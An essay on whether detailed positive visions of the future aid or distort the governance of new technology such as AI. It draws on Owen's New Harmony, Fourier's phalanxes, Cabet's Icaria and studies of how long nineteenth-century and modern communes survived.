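# Do detailed positive visions of the future help or distort the governance of new technology?

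## What a positive vision is and how it could affect decisions

For about two hundred years, reformers, governments and companies have published descriptions of a good future and asked people to help bring it about with money, votes, labour or land. Some are a few hopeful sentences long, while others specify a daily timetable. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether these descriptions do any good. A society with a detailed picture of the future it wants might make better decisions, or it might make larger mistakes. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build it have begun publishing such descriptions themselves.

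Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a concrete vision moves a discussion forward more than a hedged and abstract one, even if most of the details prove wrong. Others think that a detailed plan for a good society makes the people who draw it up reckless, because almost any sacrifice seems small compared with the goal. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* (1948) that people committed to one blueprint end up having to crush those who prefer another. A writer in Salon (2023) made a similar charge against technology leaders who promise that AI will cure all diseases and open up space, warning that the pursuit of utopia can do profound harm to whoever stands in the way.

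Taken literally, the two claims are compatible, because Amodei's is about discussion and Popper's is about what people do once they have power and a fixed aim. People could use the same vision to clarify a debate and later to excuse a bad policy. Popper added that he had no objection to political ideals as such.

### The terms

A positive vision is a public description of a desired future, offered as a reason to act now. Friedrich Engels gave one when he wrote that socialism would have to end the split between town and country. A blueprint is a positive vision detailed enough to build from, with institutions, numbers or rules specified. *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist David Leopold's study of why Marx and Engels refused to write blueprints, gives the example of the French reformer Henri de Saint-Simon, who sketched the membership rules of the maritime council that would look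 after the naval budget in the coming industrial order. The difference between a vision and a blueprint is one of degree, and Engels accepted very little detail. He thought it legitimate to say that the split between town and country must end, but utopian to prescribe the arrangement that would replace it.

An end state is the finished society a vision describes, as opposed to the steps or institutions that lead there. Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 describes almost only an end state. As FARSIGHT's *The ambiguity of utopia* retells it, a sailor comes home with news of an island that has already abolished poverty and private property. A promise to build a hospital in every district is also a positive vision, but it has no end state in this sense.

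Scenarios and forecasts also differ from visions, because they don't have to describe a future anyone wants. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, from the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about things like prices and the rate of technological change. Scenarios usually come in sets. Climate researchers, for example, combine five families of socio-economic scenarios with different levels of warming. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "half the new cars sold here in 2035 will be electric", which anyone can check when the time comes.

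In practice people mix wishes with forecasts. "Our cities will be free of cars by 2040" may be either or a bit of both, and a speaker who doesn't say which gets some of the authority of a forecast without the risk of being wrong.

Governance means the laws, regulators, standards, budgets and voluntary rules a society uses to steer a technology. The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies that advises governments on policy. Its *Emerging technology governance* (2023) includes in governance the political, economic and administrative authority over a technology from development through to use. The OECD's recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) is an example of governance that is not a statute.

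### How a vision could help

An imagined future, such as a description of the year 2050, matters through the decisions people make today, because people can only intervene in the present, as Armin Grunwald, a scholar of technology assessment, points out. Technology assessment is the study of how new technologies will affect society, usually done for policymakers. In *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) list some of the decisions that imagined futures can affect: which research gets funded, how regulators act, and how buyers take up a product.

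A vision may give people a common goal. Hausstein and Lösch (2020), in *Clash of Visions*, argue that visions give people a direction and something to talk about, help different groups coordinate, and rouse an audience by making action seem obligatory. In the case studies behind this list, new alliances and networks formed around a vision even where some of the parties did not believe its promises. This kind of agreement is more modest than a shared belief in the vision, and probably easier to reach. The University of Sussex's *Visions and Fantasies of the Sustainable Future* (2020) makes a related point about energy policy, where a powerful symbol can unite disparate groups in one coalition.

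Amodei's argument rests on a different benefit, which is that detail exposes a vision's assumptions. A vague promise gives critics nothing specific to challenge. The plan for The Line, the Saudi crown prince's proposed indoor city, specifies a length of 170 kilometres and a population of nine million, so an engineer can ask how people would get out in a fire, and an economist can ask who would pay. An imagined society can also be used to criticize the existing one. In 1519 Erasmus read More's *Utopia* as an account of what goes wrong in real commonwealths, and Leopold counts both this kind of criticism and thought experiments among the proper uses of utopias.

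A positive vision could also affect how much effort people put into reaching it. Leopold recalls the hero of William Morris's novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), a socialist worn down by day-to-day activism who longs to see a single day of the future he is working for. On this account, the detail in a utopia makes the goal vivid, and it may motivate readers even if they follow none of it to the letter. This is a good observation about the novel, but whether readers actually do more as a result is a separate empirical question.

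A vision can also provide a standard for judging policy. Hausstein (2020), in *The Enduring Quest for the Future and Its Consequences for Scientific Inquiry*, describes visions as standards people use to measure the gap between an unsatisfactory present and the future they want. Without such a standard, it is hard to rank problems that all look urgent. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this point in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), using the example of whether to speed up AI for medical cures or slow it down for security. Solving the most immediate problem first does not settle that question, because both sides can name an immediate problem.

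### How it could distort

Most visions are attractive because of their end state, but the burdens usually fall earlier, on the people who live through its construction. An author can leave out these burdens without lying, by describing the end state at length and the construction briefly. The published picture of The Line has fast transport, food grown indoors and more time for friendship. The plans for the wider project also include biometric tracking and AI surveillance, and critics have asked whether the result would be a dystopia.

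Timing is another difficulty, known in technology policy as the Collingridge dilemma. Rules made early may constrain a technology too much, because nobody yet knows what it will do, while rules made late may be expensive or impossible to apply. Selin (2014) explains in *Negotiating Plausibility* that waiting doesn't solve the problem, because early choices about a technology build on one another and can shut out better systems. Positive visions tend to appear early, when influence is greatest and knowledge is poorest. They might steer a technology well while it is still easy to change, or they might commit a country for a century to a bad choice, such as the wrong railway gauge.

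Visions also compete for attention, and when one dominates, people can stop considering the others. Lösch and colleagues argue that every imagined future favours some options at the expense of others, and often presents the favoured ones as the inevitable answer to a current problem. They give the example of the unexamined assumption that traffic will always mean cars. Low-technology answers, and those that involve no new technology, are the kind that people overlook.

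Lastly, a vision can lend authority to people who profit from it. Hausstein sums up the contest to define the future as "You name it, you gain it." She and Lösch treat visions as economic assets, drawing on earlier work about industries that attract capital for products they have so far only imagined. Amodei explained that he had previously said little about AI's benefits partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist.

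Several of these harms come from the same features as the benefits. A goal can unite a coalition because it leaves out aims that would have divided the members, but some members wanted those aims. A shared standard makes policies comparable by leaving out whatever it doesn't measure. Asking whether visions in general are good or bad is therefore not much use, and neither is hoping for one that has only the benefits.

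### Five questions to ask of a vision

Leopold defends blueprints against the objection, made by some readers of Marx, that a detailed plan robs later generations of the freedom to choose. He replies that the mere existence of a plan takes no option away from anyone. A guidebook may insist that no trip to Paris is complete without the Eiffel Tower, but a tourist who dislikes heights can ignore it. This seems right about guidebooks, but a ministry or a dominant company, unlike a guidebook's author, can sometimes remove the alternatives to its plan. Judging a vision therefore requires looking at its context as well as its text, and five questions cover most of what matters about that context.

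1. Who wrote the vision, and what do they gain from it? acatech's *Technology Futures*, from the German academy of engineering, starts from the premise that no picture of a technological future is objective, and asks authors to disclose the values, agendas and interests behind theirs. An author who stands to gain has a reason to be generous about benefits and brief about risks. That does not make the author wrong, and the people who know most about a technology are often the ones selling it, but it tells the reader which claims to check first.

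2. Can people refuse it? Where they can, a bad plan mostly harms volunteers, and their leaving is a signal that something has gone wrong. Where they cannot, the authors may hear nothing until the damage is large. The German philosopher Ernst Bloch, who defended utopian thinking when it was out of fashion, put the danger at the point where somebody forces an image of the future on the world.

3. Can it be tried small and revised? No planner can foresee all the circumstances a plan will meet. Leopold compares this with a person's plans for the next fifteen years, which are worth making although a death or a chance job will upset them, provided the person is ready to change them. Authors differ a good deal on this. Charles Fourier wanted every detail of his ideal community followed to the letter, while Robert Owen, whose plans were also minute, was readier to let later generations work things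 out. Detail and rigidity are separate properties, then. For technologies, the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* recommends experiments under a regulator's supervision, which is one way to try a thing small.

4. Does it state its costs and conditions? If a plan works only when energy is cheap, or when rival states cooperate, then readers who know this can watch for the condition to fail. If they do not know it, supporters can explain away any disappointment as a delay.

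5. Does anyone compare it with rivals? A single vision invites a yes or a no. Two or three side by side show what each one gives up, and Lösch and colleagues add that comparison brings out assumptions that all of them share and none of them defends.

The answers can differ within a single case. A company might be candid about costs but give the public no way to decline, and the founder of a small community that anyone may leave might never have considered an alternative.

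### What the historical record can show

Most of the evidence on how visions work out comes from history, and the historical record is a biased sample. People remember the visions that ended in catastrophe and the few that ended in a lasting achievement, but visions that nobody acted on usually left no record. We therefore can't tell what share of visions did harm, did good, or had no effect. MacAskill considers it obvious that utopianism has a bad track record, and points to the many ideal societies in books since Plato's *Republic* that now look dystopian. Those books are a reason for humility about anyone's idea of perfection, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when people act on such ideas, since nobody adopted most of them as a programme.

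Successes are also overlooked because a hope, once fulfilled, stops looking like a vision. Popper, himself a critic of utopianism, pointed out that sceptics had once declared it impossible to have workable institutions that suppress crime without tyranny. Few people now would think of a police force as a utopian vision that came true.

Even where the record is full, no one knows what would have happened without the vision. Suppose a government publishes a vision of a "smart" electricity grid, one that uses data to match supply with demand, and fifteen years later the country has such a grid. The vision may have brought it about, or engineers may have needed one anyway once solar panels spread. Schulz-Schaeffer (2012), in *Scenarios as Patterns of Orientation*, complained of a lack of secure knowledge about how ideas of future technology influence innovation. He added that researchers had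 mostly studied broad visions, though he suspected that more specific ones work differently. The argument over blueprints is about the specific ones. Eight years later Hausstein and Lösch, who have studied the smart grid in Germany, still specified that by the "effectiveness" of a vision they did not mean cause and effect. Their four functions are best read as describing what happens around influential visions, not as measuring what those visions changed.

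The influence of a vision is hardest to separate from the power of the people promoting it. Hausstein and Lösch observe that attention, money and networks give some visions more credibility than others. The visions that seem to have changed history are therefore often those of people who could have changed it anyway, with a different text or none. Similarly, when a dictatorship with a blueprint starves or imprisons its subjects, the blueprint may have driven the cruelty, or it may have been an excuse for cruelty that would have happened without it. Comparing similar visions held by powerful and weak groups would help, but such pairs are rare. The closest test of a blueprint by itself is a case in which the planners had a detailed plan and some land but no way to force anyone to stay.

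## The model communities of Owen, Fourier and Cabet, 1820s to 1850s

Reformers ran something close to that test many times in the United States before the Civil War. Cheng (2014) reports in *The Shape of Utopia* that Americans founded a hundred or more cooperative colonies between the 1830s and the 1850s. Most were what people now call intentional communities, groups that choose to live together under shared rules to realise an ideal. The founders expected the rest of the country to watch and then copy them.

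### Why reformers built models

The founders were reacting to the factory system and the market economy that came with it. In Britain, cotton mills employed small children for thirteen hours a day or more, and when the wars with Napoleon ended in 1815, many adults had no work at all. According to Cheng, the United States changed within a lifetime from an economy of farms and small trade to one of wages and credit, and dissenters feared losing a republic of independent equals. Few of the people who suffered could do much through politics. Most British workers had no vote, and the law forbade them to form unions until 1824. Starting a village, however, took only land, money and volunteers. In *Twelve Months in New Harmony* (1827), Brown, a member of the most famous such village, mentions cheap vacant land and a mild government as reasons for trying the idea in America.

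The historian Arthur Bestor called these villages "patent-office models of the good society". American inventors had to send the government a small working model of a machine to patent it, and Bestor thought the reformers meant to demonstrate a new society in the same way. His definition of such a community, reproduced in *Communitarian Movements and Utopian Communities*, includes a reliance on imitation to spread its system, which would have made revolution unnecessary. According to Penn Press, which published Bestor's *Backwoods Utopias*, he argued that people could believe in this method only while American institutions still seemed flexible, and that the belief had weakened by the end of the century.

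The comparison with patents also suggests a difficulty with testing a society on a small scale. A small loom works much like a large one, but a village of a few hundred volunteers does not represent a country, which also includes everyone who would never have volunteered.

### New Harmony, 1825 to 1827

Robert Owen, a Welshman who grew rich in the cotton trade, believed that surroundings form people's characters and that better surroundings would therefore produce better people. In 1817 he proposed housing Britain's unemployed in villages of about 1,200 people, each a large square of buildings surrounded by its own farmland, with shared kitchens and schools. Parliament did not take up the idea. In 1824 an agent offered him a complete town in Indiana.

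The sellers were the Harmonists, a German religious sect who had built the place in ten years, prospered there, and now wanted to go back to Pennsylvania. John Humphrey Noyes, in *History of American Socialisms* (1870), gives the price as $150,000 and the land as 30,000 acres, about a tenth of it under cultivation (other accounts say 20,000 acres). The sale included mills, orchards, vineyards and large brick halls, so Owen's followers began with most of what a new settlement lacks. Noyes was partial, since he led a religious community himself and credited religion with the Harmonists' success. But he took most of his facts from the papers of A. J. Macdonald, a Scottish printer and disciple of Owen who had spent twelve years visiting communities and writing to their members.

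Owen opened the experiment on 27 April 1825. He told his audience that people could not pass straight from an irrational society to a rational one, so they would spend three years in a "half-way house" before they held property in common. He had invited the industrious and well-disposed of all nations, and he set no test for entry. Eight hundred people arrived within weeks, and by December the town held about a thousand.

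*New Harmony* (Pears, 1933) collects the letters of Thomas and Sarah Pears, who moved to Owen's community from Pittsburgh with seven children and had to share three rooms and a kitchen with another family. Thomas worked on the accounts, which were complicated. Each family had credit at the town store, a committee decided what each member's work was worth, and nobody could draw more than $180 a year in food and clothing. Women who spent their days on their own households did not count as members, and earned credit only for jobs they did for the society, such as sewing. Members complained when they first learned how little credit they had, but Thomas reported that their dissatisfaction vanished after Owen gave a speech.

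Owen left for Britain in June and was away for seven of the experiment's first nine months. The town's band gave concerts on Fridays, and 130 children went to school at public expense. Production went less well. Soap and glue were the only goods the town manufactured in surplus. It had machinery for making woollen cloth on a large scale but, according to *Notes on Arthur Bestor's 'Backwoods Utopias'* (2010), lacked people who knew how to run it. Pigs got into the gardens, and the community had to buy vegetables.

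Noyes counts seven constitutions at New Harmony in seventeen months. Owen returned in January 1826, liked what he saw, and cut the three-year trial short. On 5 February the members adopted their second constitution, which created a Community of Equality with common property and an executive council. Within two weeks the council had proved unworkable, and the members asked Owen to run the town himself. In April, when some members wanted to break up the estate, he chose a nucleus of twenty-five people to admit the rest, subject to his veto. At the end of May a mass meeting divided the population into four societies, each of which would buy its own land and trade with the others in paper money. In August another meeting abolished every office and appointed three dictators. In September Owen proposed a community under himself and four men of his choice, with no change to the government for five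 years, and many people left.

Several of these disputes were about property. *The Untold Story of Utopian Communes In America* (Of-Hearts, 2016), drawing on a history by Chris Jennings, recounts that radicals wanted Owen, who owned the town, to give it to the community, but nobody could say who the community was. Owen was losing money and began to drive harder bargains with the new societies. Members who expected the community to end had little reason to build a barn or plant hay. By January 1827 Owen was selling lots to individuals. He gave his farewell address on 27 May and left in June, having spent about $200,000 of his own money. One resident, Alma Eveleth, wrote to Sarah Pears that the community had kept her family comfortable all winter, but that she liked individual life better: "Now we can do as we please."

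Owen's building designs, the most detailed part of his vision, had little to do with any of this. He had exhibited plans for the palaces that would replace the old village, and members often rode out with him to choose the site. One summer day a procession of men and schoolchildren marched there with axes and hoes and cleared a reported fifteen acres. When Thomas Pears last saw the site, it had one log cabin. Owen had planned the future community down to its buildings, but he had not settled who would own the land the next year or who would card the wool.

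Open admission and the freedom to leave both made the community harder to run. The *Notes* summarise Bestor's account of a vicious circle in which frustrated practical people left, and those who stayed had to support more of the idle and put up with more of the fanatical, which drove out more practical people. Owen's son Robert Dale Owen blamed equal pay, which he thought would drive the skilled and industrious out of any such association. Macdonald saw a deeper problem, which was that Owen expected the village to form its members' character, but the village could not run until they had it. The community's newspaper eventually listed the qualities a member needed, among them honesty, industry, temperance and cleanliness. Macdonald pointed out that if a thousand people already had those qualities, they would not have needed a community to acquire them.

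None of this refutes common property itself. The Harmonists had held their goods in common on the same land and done well, though their members shared a faith and obeyed a leader. The failure is better evidence that a founder should not admit everybody and leave for seven months. It also did little harm compared with other failed blueprints. Owen lost a fortune, and families like the Pearses lost a year or so and some of them caught fever, but they could go home.

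### New Lanark and the Cotton Mills Act

Owen had been much more successful earlier, when he changed an existing village gradually. In 1799 he and his partners bought the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, and he took over a village of some 2,000 people, including several hundred children from the poorhouses. He made his changes one or two at a time over about sixteen years. He stopped taking poorhouse children and hiring anyone under ten, sold sound goods at low prices in the village shop, opened schools, and cut the working day to ten and a half hours. The mills kept making money, and OpenStax's *13.2 Antebellum Communal Experiments* notes that they were reputed to be the most successful in Great Britain.

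Owen could do this partly because he was the employer. A small block of wood hung beside each worker, and its colour showed how the supervisor had rated the worker's conduct the previous day. Workers lived in the company's houses, so anyone who disliked the system could leave but would lose a home as well as a job.

In 1815 Owen drafted a bill to require similar conditions elsewhere, and Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and member of Parliament, took it up. Owen could tell a parliamentary committee in 1816 that shorter hours had hardly affected output in a working mill. Other manufacturers fought the bill for four years, and the act Parliament passed in 1819 was much weaker than Owen's draft.

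| | Owen's proposal, 1815 | Cotton Mills and Factories Act, 1819 |
|---|---|---|
| Mills covered | All textile mills | Cotton mills only |
| Minimum age | 10 | 9 |
| Longest working day, without meals | 10½ hours, up to age 18 | 12 hours, up to age 16 |
| Enforcement | Paid inspectors | Local magistrates, who could act only on sworn complaints |

The worst of these losses was enforcement, because workers who complained risked their jobs and magistrates were often friends of the mill owners. Parliament did not create a paid factory inspectorate until 1833.

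New Lanark is therefore modest evidence that a tried practice can help to change a law. Peel had carried an earlier act on mill apprentices in 1802, before Owen was well known, so some bill might have come anyway. New Lanark is stronger evidence against the idea that good models spread by themselves. Roughly 20,000 visitors toured the village in the decade after 1815, but most manufacturers among them changed nothing until a statute made them, since a competitor with longer hours might undersell them.

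### Fourier's phalanx

The French writer Charles Fourier thought Owen had misunderstood human nature. He wanted to arrange society so that the passions people already had would lead them to do useful work, and he saw no need to improve people themselves. He identified twelve basic passions, including ambition, friendship and a love of variety, and calculated that they combine into 810 types of character. A community, or "phalanx", should therefore have 1,620 people, one man and one woman of each type. Members would live in one huge building and change jobs every hour or two, working in small, competing groups of people who enjoyed the task. His plan kept private property and gave five twelfths of the profits to labour, four twelfths to capital and three twelfths to talent.

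Fourier's figure of 1,620, though precise, was based on 810 types of person that he had deduced rather than observed. He never put his theories into practice, according to IHLC's *Constructing Utopias*, an exhibition from the University of Illinois.

Americans took up Fourier's system after Albert Brisbane studied it in France and promoted it in a regular column in the *New York Tribune*. Brisbane left out many of the stranger parts and raised the planned population to between 1,800 and 2,000. He also sketched the main building and its grounds. Such drawings helped recruit people, and Cheng argues that a measured plan gave credibility to the most improbable ventures. In 1856 about eighty people bought shares in a vegetarian, anti-slavery colony in Kansas whose prospectus showed an eight-sided town drawn to scale, but the colony broke up within months.

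Counts of American phalanxes range from twenty-eight (OpenStax) to nearly forty (the IHLC exhibition). The phalanxes were joint-stock companies. According to UT Austin's *Utopian Communities*, women in them had equal pay and an equal part in decisions, which few other American institutions offered in the 1840s.

Brook Farm, outside Boston, began in 1841 as a farm and school where the former minister George Ripley and his friends combined manual work with study. It never had more than about a hundred members. In 1844 they adopted Fourier's system and put their money into a large central building. The building was unfinished and uninsured when it burned down in March 1846, and the community, already in debt, closed the next year. The North American Phalanx in New Jersey was more businesslike and lasted from 1843 to 1855, far longer than most. Its members worked in Fourier's groups and kept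 careful accounts of hours. Some of them left to found a rival community nearby. A fire then destroyed the mills in 1854, and the remaining members chose to sell up rather than rebuild.

By Noyes's figures, the North American Phalanx had 112 members on 673 acres, about seven per cent of the 1,620 people Fourier specified. Even the Clarkson association in New York State, with 420, had only about a quarter. Fourier's followers could therefore say, correctly, that nobody had tried the real plan. But hardly anybody could gather 1,620 people of the correct temperaments all at once, so the detailed requirements that made the plan look scientific also made it very hard to test.

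### Icaria

Étienne Cabet, a French lawyer and politician, put his blueprint into a novel. *Voyage en Icarie* (1840) describes a nation that has abolished money and private property, where the state decides what people eat and wear and which books they may read. Many French artisans read it. According to the Bureau of Public Secrets, an online archive of radical writing, Cabet did not at first imagine that anyone would want to carry it out. But his followers pressed him, and in 1847 he called for a colony of ten or twenty thousand people in America. He expected millions of converts within a few years.

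Sixty-nine Icarian men sailed for Texas in February 1848. Their land lay in scattered plots, so they could not live side by side, and fever soon drove the survivors back to New Orleans. In March 1849 a larger party with Cabet reached Nauvoo, Illinois, a town the Mormons had abandoned three years earlier. *Saints and Soldiers of Humanity* (Jaggi, 2003) describes Cabet's fascination with the shell of the burnt Mormon temple. He bought it almost at once and planned to turn it into a common house with schools, a library and an observatory. A storm knocked down the walls in 1850, and the Icarians used some of the stones for a school.

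At its height Nauvoo had about 500 Icarians. Cabet governed them strictly, banning tobacco and talking at work, and in 1855 he tried to change the constitution to give himself more power. The majority refused and expelled him in 1856. He took about 180 supporters to St Louis and died there within days. Most of the others moved to Iowa, where younger members later fell out with older ones and the colony split again. The last Icarians dissolved their community in 1898.

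Cabet's novel describes a people united under a wise founder. The settlers had his text and still disagreed about what it required, but they could vote and were free to leave. In a country with an army and closed borders, Cabet's attempt to expand his powers might have ended differently.

### The Saint-Simonians

Henri de Saint-Simon, who died in 1825, wanted power to pass from nobles and soldiers to scientists, engineers, bankers and manufacturers, who would organise the whole country for production. He never founded a village, but for a few years his followers behaved like the other utopians. Led by Prosper Enfantin, they formed a church, and in 1832 about forty of them moved to a house outside Paris, where they wore waistcoats that buttoned at the back so that nobody could dress without help. A court sent Enfantin to prison that year.

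The members then went back to their professions, and several of them became powerful. Michel Chevalier had sketched a system of bank-financed railways and steamship lines that would join Europe to the Mediterranean and the East. The brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire opened a railway from Paris to Saint-Germain in 1837 and in 1852 founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank that raised money from investors for railways and industry. Enfantin helped to organise the railway from Paris to Lyon and the Mediterranean, and formed a society to study a canal at Suez. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who was not a Saint-Simonian, excluded Enfantin from the project and opened the canal in 1869.

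This vision spread more widely than any of the villages, and people could take part in it without moving. How much difference it made is uncertain, because Britain built its railways without Saint-Simon, and Napoleon III had his own reasons for wanting French ones. Only the parts of the vision that bankers could profit from survived. The Saint-Simonians' earlier proposal to abolish inheritance did not attract investors and was lost. The Pereires made a fortune before the Crédit Mobilier collapsed in 1867.

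### The objection from Marx and Engels, and a reply

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels respected these writers as critics of capitalism but thought their method was hopeless. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) they mocked the phalanxes and "Little Icarias" as "duodecimo editions of the New Jerusalem" (a duodecimo is a pocket-sized book). They complained that the founders had to appeal to the feelings and purses of the rich, when only a struggle by the workers themselves could change society. The *Notes* say more bluntly that the colonists had deserted the fight in the cities.

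Engels later argued in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880) that Owen, Fourier and Saint-Simon had to invent solutions out of their own heads because they wrote before industrial capitalism was mature. The more detail they added, he said, the more they drifted into fantasy. He thought a new society would grow out of conflicts in the existing one, and that nobody needed to design it beforehand.

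Fourier's 810 character types illustrate what Engels meant. Owen's reliance on his own money also supports the first complaint, since it left him owning a town that was supposed to belong to everyone. The conclusion that design is unnecessary is much weaker. New Harmony broke down over how to value work, admit members and transfer property. Its members needed more planning for these practical matters, which would have been just as pressing if workers had won the town in a revolution.

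Defenders of the communities reply that lifespan is the wrong measure, because the communities' ideas outlived them. Coulthard (2019), in *Liberating Ourselves*, treats them as a single social movement in which people and methods passed from one community to the next. New Harmony's residents set up a public library and schools for both sexes, and Robert Dale Owen later sponsored, as a congressman, the law that created the Smithsonian Institution. The *Notes* observe that public schooling and social insurance, both aims at New Harmony, became common elsewhere later in the century. This supports the defenders less than it seems to, because Massachusetts and other states built public schools for their own reasons, and Bestor, in this account, argued that the spread of public schools made it harder for communities to recruit.

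Engels himself linked every real advance for English workers to Owen's name, and credited him with the 1819 act and cooperative societies. The cooperatives are the better example. In 1844 a group of weavers and other tradesmen in Rochdale, near Manchester, several of them followers of Owen, opened a small shop. They sold unadulterated food, gave each member one vote, and shared out the profits in proportion to what people bought. In their founding rules they also promised to set up a self-supporting colony of the kind Owen had wanted. They never built it, but thousands of other societies copied the shop.

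## How long intentional communities lasted, and what that shows

New Harmony and Nauvoo are famous partly because they failed dramatically, so they are a poor guide to what usually happened. A. J. Macdonald, the Scottish printer whose papers Noyes used, wanted a complete record. In March 1851 he sent leading socialists twenty-one questions, including how their communities admitted members, who owned the land, and when and why the communities broke up. He died of cholera in 1854, before he could publish the answers.

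Noyes used these papers to list 45 communities that grew out of enthusiasm for Owen in the 1820s or Fourier in the 1840s. Of the 31 whose lifespans he tallied, twelve had lasted less than a year and only three more than five years. He estimated that the communities held about 1,000 acres each, and believed that nearly all had bought far more land than they could pay for. He thought farming was a slow way to clear a debt and would have advised them to open a factory. Former members more often blamed one another. One cited "the deficiency of wealth, wisdom and goodness" as the reason the Ohio Phalanx ended.

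Noyes contrasted these failures with eight religious communities, most of them rich and all between 21 and 156 years old. He concluded that earnest religion held people together. But he took most of them from the notes of a traveller who had stayed in communities that still existed in the 1850s. A religious community that had collapsed by then could not appear on the list, while nearly all the secular ones in Macdonald's papers had already collapsed. A fair comparison has to draw both groups from the same records.

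### Survival rates

*Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities* (Stephan and Stephan, 1973) compared religious and secular communities founded between 1776 and 1900 in what are now the 48 contiguous states. It covered all 143 communities with readily available records and counted a community as religious if all its members practised a single faith. After ten years, 63 per cent of the religious communities still existed, and 17 per cent of the secular ones did.

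Suppose that a commune runs the same risk of closing, *q*, every year. Its chance of lasting ten years is then (1 − *q*)^10. For the secular communes, setting this equal to 0.17 gives *q* = 1 − 0.17^(1/10), or about 16 per cent a year. For the religious communes, 1 − 0.63^(1/10) gives about 4.5 per cent. At those rates, half of the secular communes would close within about four years, and half of the religious ones within about fifteen.

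More than a third of the communities in Noyes's tally ended in their first year, so the 16 per cent figure probably understates the risk at the start and overstates it later.

The average lifespans usually quoted come from a different study, *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), by the anthropologist Richard Sosis. Wilson (2015), an evolutionary biologist, gives its results as 25.3 years for religious communes and 6.4 for secular ones, with 2.1 for those that followed Owen and 3.2 for those that followed Fourier. According to Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, the sample was 200 nineteenth-century American communes, and the religious ones were two to four times likelier to survive each year. That works as a statement about odds, which at the yearly rates above are about 21 to 1 for a religious commune and 5 to 1 for a secular one. It cannot be true of probabilities,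 because a secular commune already had roughly an 84 per cent chance of surviving a year, so that chance could not double.

A few long-lived communities can raise such averages considerably. The durations Noyes lists for the Fourier era also average about 3.2 years, but two of the roughly twenty communities, Hopedale and the North American Phalanx, account for 29 of the 70 total years. Half of the communities lasted two years or less. An average for religious communes also depends on whether the Shakers, who had eighteen large settlements in Noyes's day, count as one community or eighteen.

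In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), Bader, Mencken and Parker looked for the same pattern among modern communes. They traced 454 communities from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes were again more likely to survive, though the difference was much smaller than in the nineteenth century.

| Study | Measure | Religious | Secular | Implied closures per year (religious / secular) |
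|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan, 143 communes | Survived ten years | 63% | 17% | 4.5% / 16% |
| Sosis, 200 communes | Average life | 25.3 years | 6.4 years | 4% / 14% |
| Bader and colleagues, 454 communes | Survived 1995 to 2000 | 86% | 78% | 3% / 5% |

The last column assumes a constant risk of closure. The two historical studies agree closely, but they must include many of the same communities, so neither is a fully independent check on the other. The modern rates are not strictly comparable with the historical ones, because most communes in the directory had already survived the early years, when closure is more likely. Bader and colleagues also left out 96 communes that they could not trace. If all of those had closed, the share that closed within five years would rise from 19 to 33 per cent.

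They then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others steady. Religion no longer had a significant effect. Communes that owned their land had two and a half times the odds of surviving, each extra year of age raised the odds by 8 per cent, and doubling the membership raised them by about 39 per cent. (The paper's own gloss on membership, that a 1 per cent increase made survival 60 per cent likelier, misreads the coefficient.)

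Bader and colleagues go too far in concluding that most earlier researchers were wrong about religion. They still estimated that religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of surviving, though only 233 communes had complete data and the effect could have been chance. The religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If religion helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its benefit. The directory also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that has held property in common for centuries.

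### Commitment and its price

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter thought that how long a community lasted depended on the demands it made on its members, which religious communities happened to be good at making. She compared 30 American communities of the nineteenth century and counted one as successful if it lasted 25 years, about a generation. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) she distinguished three kinds of commitment, each produced by two processes.

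- Commitment to staying comes from sacrifice, such as giving up alcohol or sex, and from investment, such as handing over property.
- Commitment to the other members comes from renouncing competing ties, including those of the couple and the family, and from communion, which means shared work, meals and ritual.
- Commitment to the rules comes from mortification, such as confessing faults in public, and from surrender to a higher authority. Her 1972 book calls the last of these transcendence, according to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a podcast episode about it.

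The German sect that later founded the Amana colonies in Iowa used most of these. One member contributed $100,000. Couples could marry only with the consent of a spirit that spoke through the sect's mediums, and they then had to undergo a public humiliation. New Harmony, by contrast, had asked newcomers for almost nothing.

Long-lived communities used such practices more than short-lived ones. But every community in Kanter's sample that reached 25 years was religious, so her data could not show whether the practices would have worked without the religion. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected that she counted a practice as present if a community had ever used it. The Harmonists, for example, took up celibacy a few years after they settled in Pennsylvania, and the Zoar community in Ohio began with it and later gave it up. John Hall, who reanalysed her data, found that a shared ethnic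 background was also associated with strong commitment. Many of the long-lived communities were German-speaking, and some may have lasted because members who left would have had to start again in a foreign language, often without the property they had handed over.

Costly signalling theory gives a more exact account of why harsh demands might help. Any group that shares its income attracts people who want to receive more than they contribute. Asking applicants whether they are sincere won't identify these people, because everyone will say yes. Suppose communal life is worth one unit a year more to a member than life outside. Someone who plans to stay two years gains two units, and someone who plans to stay twenty gains twenty. If joining requires a sacrifice worth five units, only the person planning to stay twenty years will think it worthwhile. The sacrifice keeps out the uncommitted and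 shows existing members that a newcomer can be trusted.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They recorded what each commune demanded of its members, including restrictions on food, dress, sex, private property and contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but Wilson reports that the number of demands made no difference among secular ones. The theory on its own predicts that sacrifice should help both kinds of commune last.

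The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, cited by Bader and colleagues, offer one possible reason. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so an uncomfortable life does not prove their beliefs wrong. Members of a secular commune expect to be better off now, and they can check whether they are. Cabet's followers, for example, could reasonably ask what a ban on tobacco was for. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to accumulate rules.

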